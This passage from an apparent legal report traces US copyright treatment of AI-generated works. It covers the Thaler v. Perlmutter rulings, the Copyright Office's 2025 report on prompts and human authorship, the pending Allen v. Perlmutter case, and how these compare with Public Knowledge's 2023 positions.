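Much of the short right seems designed for people like the illustrator, who could register cheaply and bring a claim without a lawyer. But if a large company copied her picture, it could opt out of the Board, and Garcia and Rose did not say whether she could then enforce the right in federal court. If she could not, the company could keep copying the picture.

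A publisher could also use the right, by registering thousands of AI-generated covers and requiring freelancers to sign over their short-term rights along with everything else. It would lose little money from a 5-year term on a book that earns most of its money in the first year. Garcia has since made this objection to a different proposal, in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*. Hogg and Garcia (2026) argued there that a new property right in digital replicas of people's voices and faces would mainly help established entertainment companies acquire and exploit those rights.

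The group's best reply is that the right would be too weak to satisfy a studio. A studio with a valuable film wants decades of protection, court orders against pirates and large damages. If the short right offered none of these, the studio would still need human authors to get full copyright, and the leverage Doctorow describes would survive. The Board also limits each claimant to thirty cases a year, which matters far more to a company with a huge catalog than to one artist. Congress could go further and reserve the right for individuals, or forbid them to sign it away.

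This reply works for films and other valuable properties, but it is much weaker for book covers and game assets, where a buyer may want only a few years of modest protection. Garcia and Rose said AI was already taking this kind of work.

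## The Copyright Office's 2025 report and the court rulings, 2023 to 2026

Garcia and Rose filed their comments ten weeks after a federal judge decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the first US ruling on copyright in an AI-generated picture. They did not mention the case, though the judge, like them, concluded that wholly machine-made work gets no copyright. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025, two months after the Copyright Office published its conclusions from the inquiry. By then a second lawsuit was under way in Colorado, about a picture that a person had worked on for much longer.

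### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a generative AI system he called the Creativity Machine, which produced an image he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the image, naming the machine as its author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office's Review Board, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, dated the application to 3 November 2018. Judge Patricia Millett (2025), in the appeals court's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, dated it to 19 May 2019, but the difference did not affect the case.

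The Office refused the application because no human had created the work. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, and both times he confirmed that the image "lacks traditional human authorship". He argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. He also claimed the image as a work made for hire, as if the machine were his employee. The Review Board rejected these arguments on 14 February 2022, and noted that Thaler and the machine had no contract.

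In court, Thaler added that he had instructed and directed the AI. The district judge ruled on 18 August 2023 that Thaler had raised this too late, because he had told the Office throughout that the machine worked autonomously. The judge called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and upheld the Office's refusal to register the work. Thaler's work-for-hire claim also failed, because the machine never had a copyright to pass on.

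On 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously affirmed that decision. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett looked at what its other provisions assume about authors:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which requires the ability to own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.
- After an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise some of the author's rights.
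- An owner who transfers a copyright has to sign a document.
- The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions.
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own, use and repair.

None of these provisions is a test of authorship by itself. A person without children can be an author, and Millett pointed out that married American women wrote copyrighted books in the nineteenth century when the law barred them from owning the copyrights. She argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human. Thaler's best reply was that companies can be authors under the work-for-hire rule. Millett answered that under the Act an employer is "considered the author", which lets the employer take over authorship that began with a person.

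Millett also relied on history. The Office had put the human authorship requirement in its manual by 1973, and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act in 1976. A commission that Congress had set up to study new technology concluded in 1978 that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. This came too late to guide Congress in 1976, but Millett thought it reflected the common understanding at the time. The commission also believed that a computer does only what someone directs it to. This is a poor description of generative AI, and if it were true of Midjourney, people who write prompts would have a much better claim to be authors.

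On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). This left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place without a Supreme Court ruling on the merits. The decision binds only the federal courts below the D.C. Circuit, not those in Colorado.

The decision is also narrow. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so they left open whether Congress could extend copyright to machine-made work. They did not rule on Thaler's claim that building and using the machine made him the author, since he had given up that argument. Millett wrote that disagreements over how much AI contributed to a person's work were "neither here nor there" in this case. She added that the human authorship requirement does not prevent copyright in work that people make with AI's help.

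### The Office's report of January 2025

The Office addressed those disagreements in its report of 29 January 2025. It had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of which concerned copyrightability. The vast majority of commenters agreed that existing law was adequate and that copyright does not cover wholly AI-generated material.

The U.S. Copyright Office distinguished between using AI to assist human creativity and using it to replace that creativity. The distinction depends on how a person uses AI, regardless of the system. A novelist who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book herself keeps her full copyright. The Office also registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. James Dupré sang the song, and Travis's team used an AI model to change the voice to Travis's while keeping Dupré's phrasing and timing.

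### Why prompts alone are not enough

Many of the comments were about prompts. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, and supported this with cases about people who direct someone else's work. In one, a nonprofit conceived a sculpture and hired an artist to make it. The Supreme Court recognized the artist as an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out, and the D.C. Circuit held that the nonprofit's detailed suggestions were only ideas. In another, a man who told a printer in specific detail how to combine a set of maps was the author, because the printer had only to transcribe what he wanted. By this reasoning, a person who writes prompts could be an author if the AI system's part in the work became as mechanical as the printer's.

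To show that turning a prompt into an image is not yet mechanical, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also included many terms for weather, lighting and photographic style. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, along with a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

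This experiment did not test what a very precise description can achieve, because the prompt said little about the cat itself. The outputs also varied partly because of settings. As the Office acknowledged, Midjourney users who repeat a prompt with the same "seed", a number that fixes the starting noise, get nearly identical images. But reusing a seed does not give the user much more control, because it only reproduces details that the user did not choose.

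The Office thought revising a prompt many times was like "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Under *Feist*, the effort does not count. Choosing the best result is not enough for authorship either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared the user to a shopper with an idea and good taste who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one that someone else made.

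Some commenters had again cited Jackson Pollock. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colors, layers and placement of the paint and used his own body to apply it. It added that the issue is how much control a person has, not how predictable the result is. This is a better argument than the one in the *Zarya of the Dawn* letter, which emphasized prediction.

Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag thought detailed prompts could be enough for authorship, and another commenter, Christa Laser, wrote that such prompts let users control lighting, pose, expression and setting. Napoleon Sarony controlled much the same things when he photographed Oscar Wilde. The professors' argument is strongest for a user who has a particular picture in mind and describes it closely enough to get it. The law did not require Sarony to decide where every fold of Wilde's clothing would fall.

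The Office's best answer is that even a long description leaves most of a picture unspecified. If a user asks for a frightened woman on the left, lit from below, thousands of quite different drawings would fit. So it is reasonable to doubt that most prompts make someone an author, but a rule that no prompt ever could would go too far, and the Office did not adopt one. It limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology" and said that a different conclusion might be right if users gained more control. It also warned that software that rewrites prompts automatically could reduce that control.

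### What can count as a human contribution

The Office confirmed its 2023 position that people can have copyright in their creative arrangement or modification of AI material, although prompts alone are not enough for copyright. It also recognized copyright in a person's own earlier work that remains perceptible in the output, as in Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma*. But in December 2023 the Review Board refused to register *Suryast*, which the applicant had made by having an AI app apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The photograph was not clearly visible in the result. The illustrator with the lighthouse sketch would risk the same refusal if the AI changed her drawing too much when turning it into an oil painting.

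Midjourney and similar services also let users mark one region of a picture and regenerate it with a new prompt. The Office wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a person control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether that is creative enough depends on the case, and the Office generally does not accept an arrangement of only two or three elements.

On 30 January 2025, the day after the report came out, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI company Invoke, made the image by generating and replacing one region after another. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. It gives him a claim against someone who copies the composition, but probably not against someone who takes a single AI-made part.

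This result is hard to reconcile with the gallery comparison. Together they imply that a person can be an author by picking many pieces and deciding where each goes, but not by picking one finished picture. That distinction makes sense for a collage, but it is weaker when the software blends the pieces together and the person chooses each one from a handful of options.

### Why the Office rejected a separate right

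The Office recommended no change to the Copyright Act and found that "the case has not been made" for a sui generis right. It accepted that Congress could create one, as it had for semiconductor chip designs in 1984 and boat hulls in 1998, but thought those laws offered few lessons for AI.

The Office's main reason was that nobody had shown a need for new incentives. AI developers already had patents, copyright in their code, trade secrets and the advantage of being first to market. The AI company Hugging Face had told the Office that the prospect of owning outputs drove "very little to no innovation" in generative AI. The Office also feared that AI material would crowd out human authors, and that legal protection would make this worse. Universal Music Group had estimated that there were already 170 million AI-generated music tracks, which threatened to dilute human musicians' royalties.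 Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, said in the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would "undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright."

The Office cited Public Knowledge once, in a footnote about proposals for a separate right. It quoted Garcia and Rose on faster, cheaper registration and lighter documentation, but did not discuss the short term of protection they proposed or their suggestion of using the Copyright Claims Board. The Office directed its objections at people who wanted to encourage more AI-generated work. Garcia and Rose had mainly proposed the right as a cheaper form of protection for small creators, and the Office did not say whether that would be worthwhile.

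### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

The dispute over prompts is now before a federal judge in Colorado. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair. He applied to register it on 21 September 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. Press coverage alerted the Office to his use of AI, and an examiner asked how he had made the image.

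According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen said he had entered prompts "at least 624 times". Once he had an image he liked, he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The examiner agreed that the retouching added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering that part if Allen excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. Allen declined, lost two requests for reconsideration and sued in September 2024.

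According to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, Allen asked the judge on 25 August 2025 to rule in his favor without a trial, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him. Allen compares his use of Midjourney with a photographer's use of a camera. He argues that he chose the scene, the elements and the tone, and that copyright has long protected works partly shaped by chance.

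The Office responded on 16 January 2026 that Allen had supplied ideas and Midjourney had turned them into a picture. In one example, a request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes. The Office also quoted Midjourney's warning that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. On photography, it cited a case in which a photographer's copyright in his picture of a father and daughter did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church. A photographer who gets a lucky shot may therefore hold a copyright that does not cover everything in the picture.

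The Office also wrote that there was no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, and that he could only accept each image or try again. This seems to understate his control, because Midjourney's variations feature let him pick an image and get new ones similar in style and composition. But this does not show that he determined the details.

Allen's case is an imperfect test of Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag's view. He refused to disclose his prompts and described only the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, color and composition, so nobody can compare his words with the picture to see how much of it he specified. The judge must also work from the record the Office had. He or she will interpret the statute independently but, according to the Office, should uphold its factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. A win for the Office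 might therefore establish only that it treated this application reasonably.

The Office wrote in a footnote that the case does not concern models released in early 2025 or later that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. These models let a user keep a face and change only the coat, which is closer to what the illustrator does with a brush than to what Allen did.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* appears to be undecided. Law360's page on the case lists no ruling, and its latest entry is a report of 20 January 2026 on the Office's brief. The Office has continued to register works made partly with AI. It had counted hundreds of these registrations by January 2025, and a year later it told the Colorado court there were thousands.

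### Comparison with Public Knowledge's 2023 positions

The following table compares these outcomes with what Bergmayer, Garcia and Rose said for the group in 2023.

| Public Knowledge in 2023 | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly machine-made work gets no copyright | Accepted | The Office and the D.C. Circuit agree |
| Congress need not rewrite the human authorship requirement | Accepted | The Office recommended no change |
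| Leaving AI-generated elements unprotected is "doctrinally sound" | Accepted by the Office | Allen is challenging this in court |
| People who create with AI tools deserve copyright in their work | Accepted in part | Human contributions qualify, but prompts alone do not |
| Any rights belong to users, not toolmakers | Unanswered | No court has had to choose between them |
| Applicants should "show their work" | Unanswered | The Office still asks for only a brief description at first |
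| A short sui generis right is worth exploring | Rejected | The Office found no case for any such right |

The D.C. Circuit's wording fits slightly awkwardly with Bergmayer's view of toolmakers. Millett wrote that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", which could include the person who built the system. She was explaining that people can have copyright in AI-assisted work, and she did not decide who would win if a developer and a user both claimed it. Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, had asked for a legal presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output, but the Office recommended no such legislation.

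Allen's application also shows what the "show their work" proposal might change. The Office already asks for evidence when it has doubts, and it obtained the unedited image from him. But he withheld the prompts, saying that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick. A documentation requirement would have made him either disclose the prompts or give up registration, though meeting it would not by itself have won him the registration he wanted.

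Because neither 2023 statement took a position on repeated prompting, they do not place Public Knowledge on either side of Allen's lawsuit.
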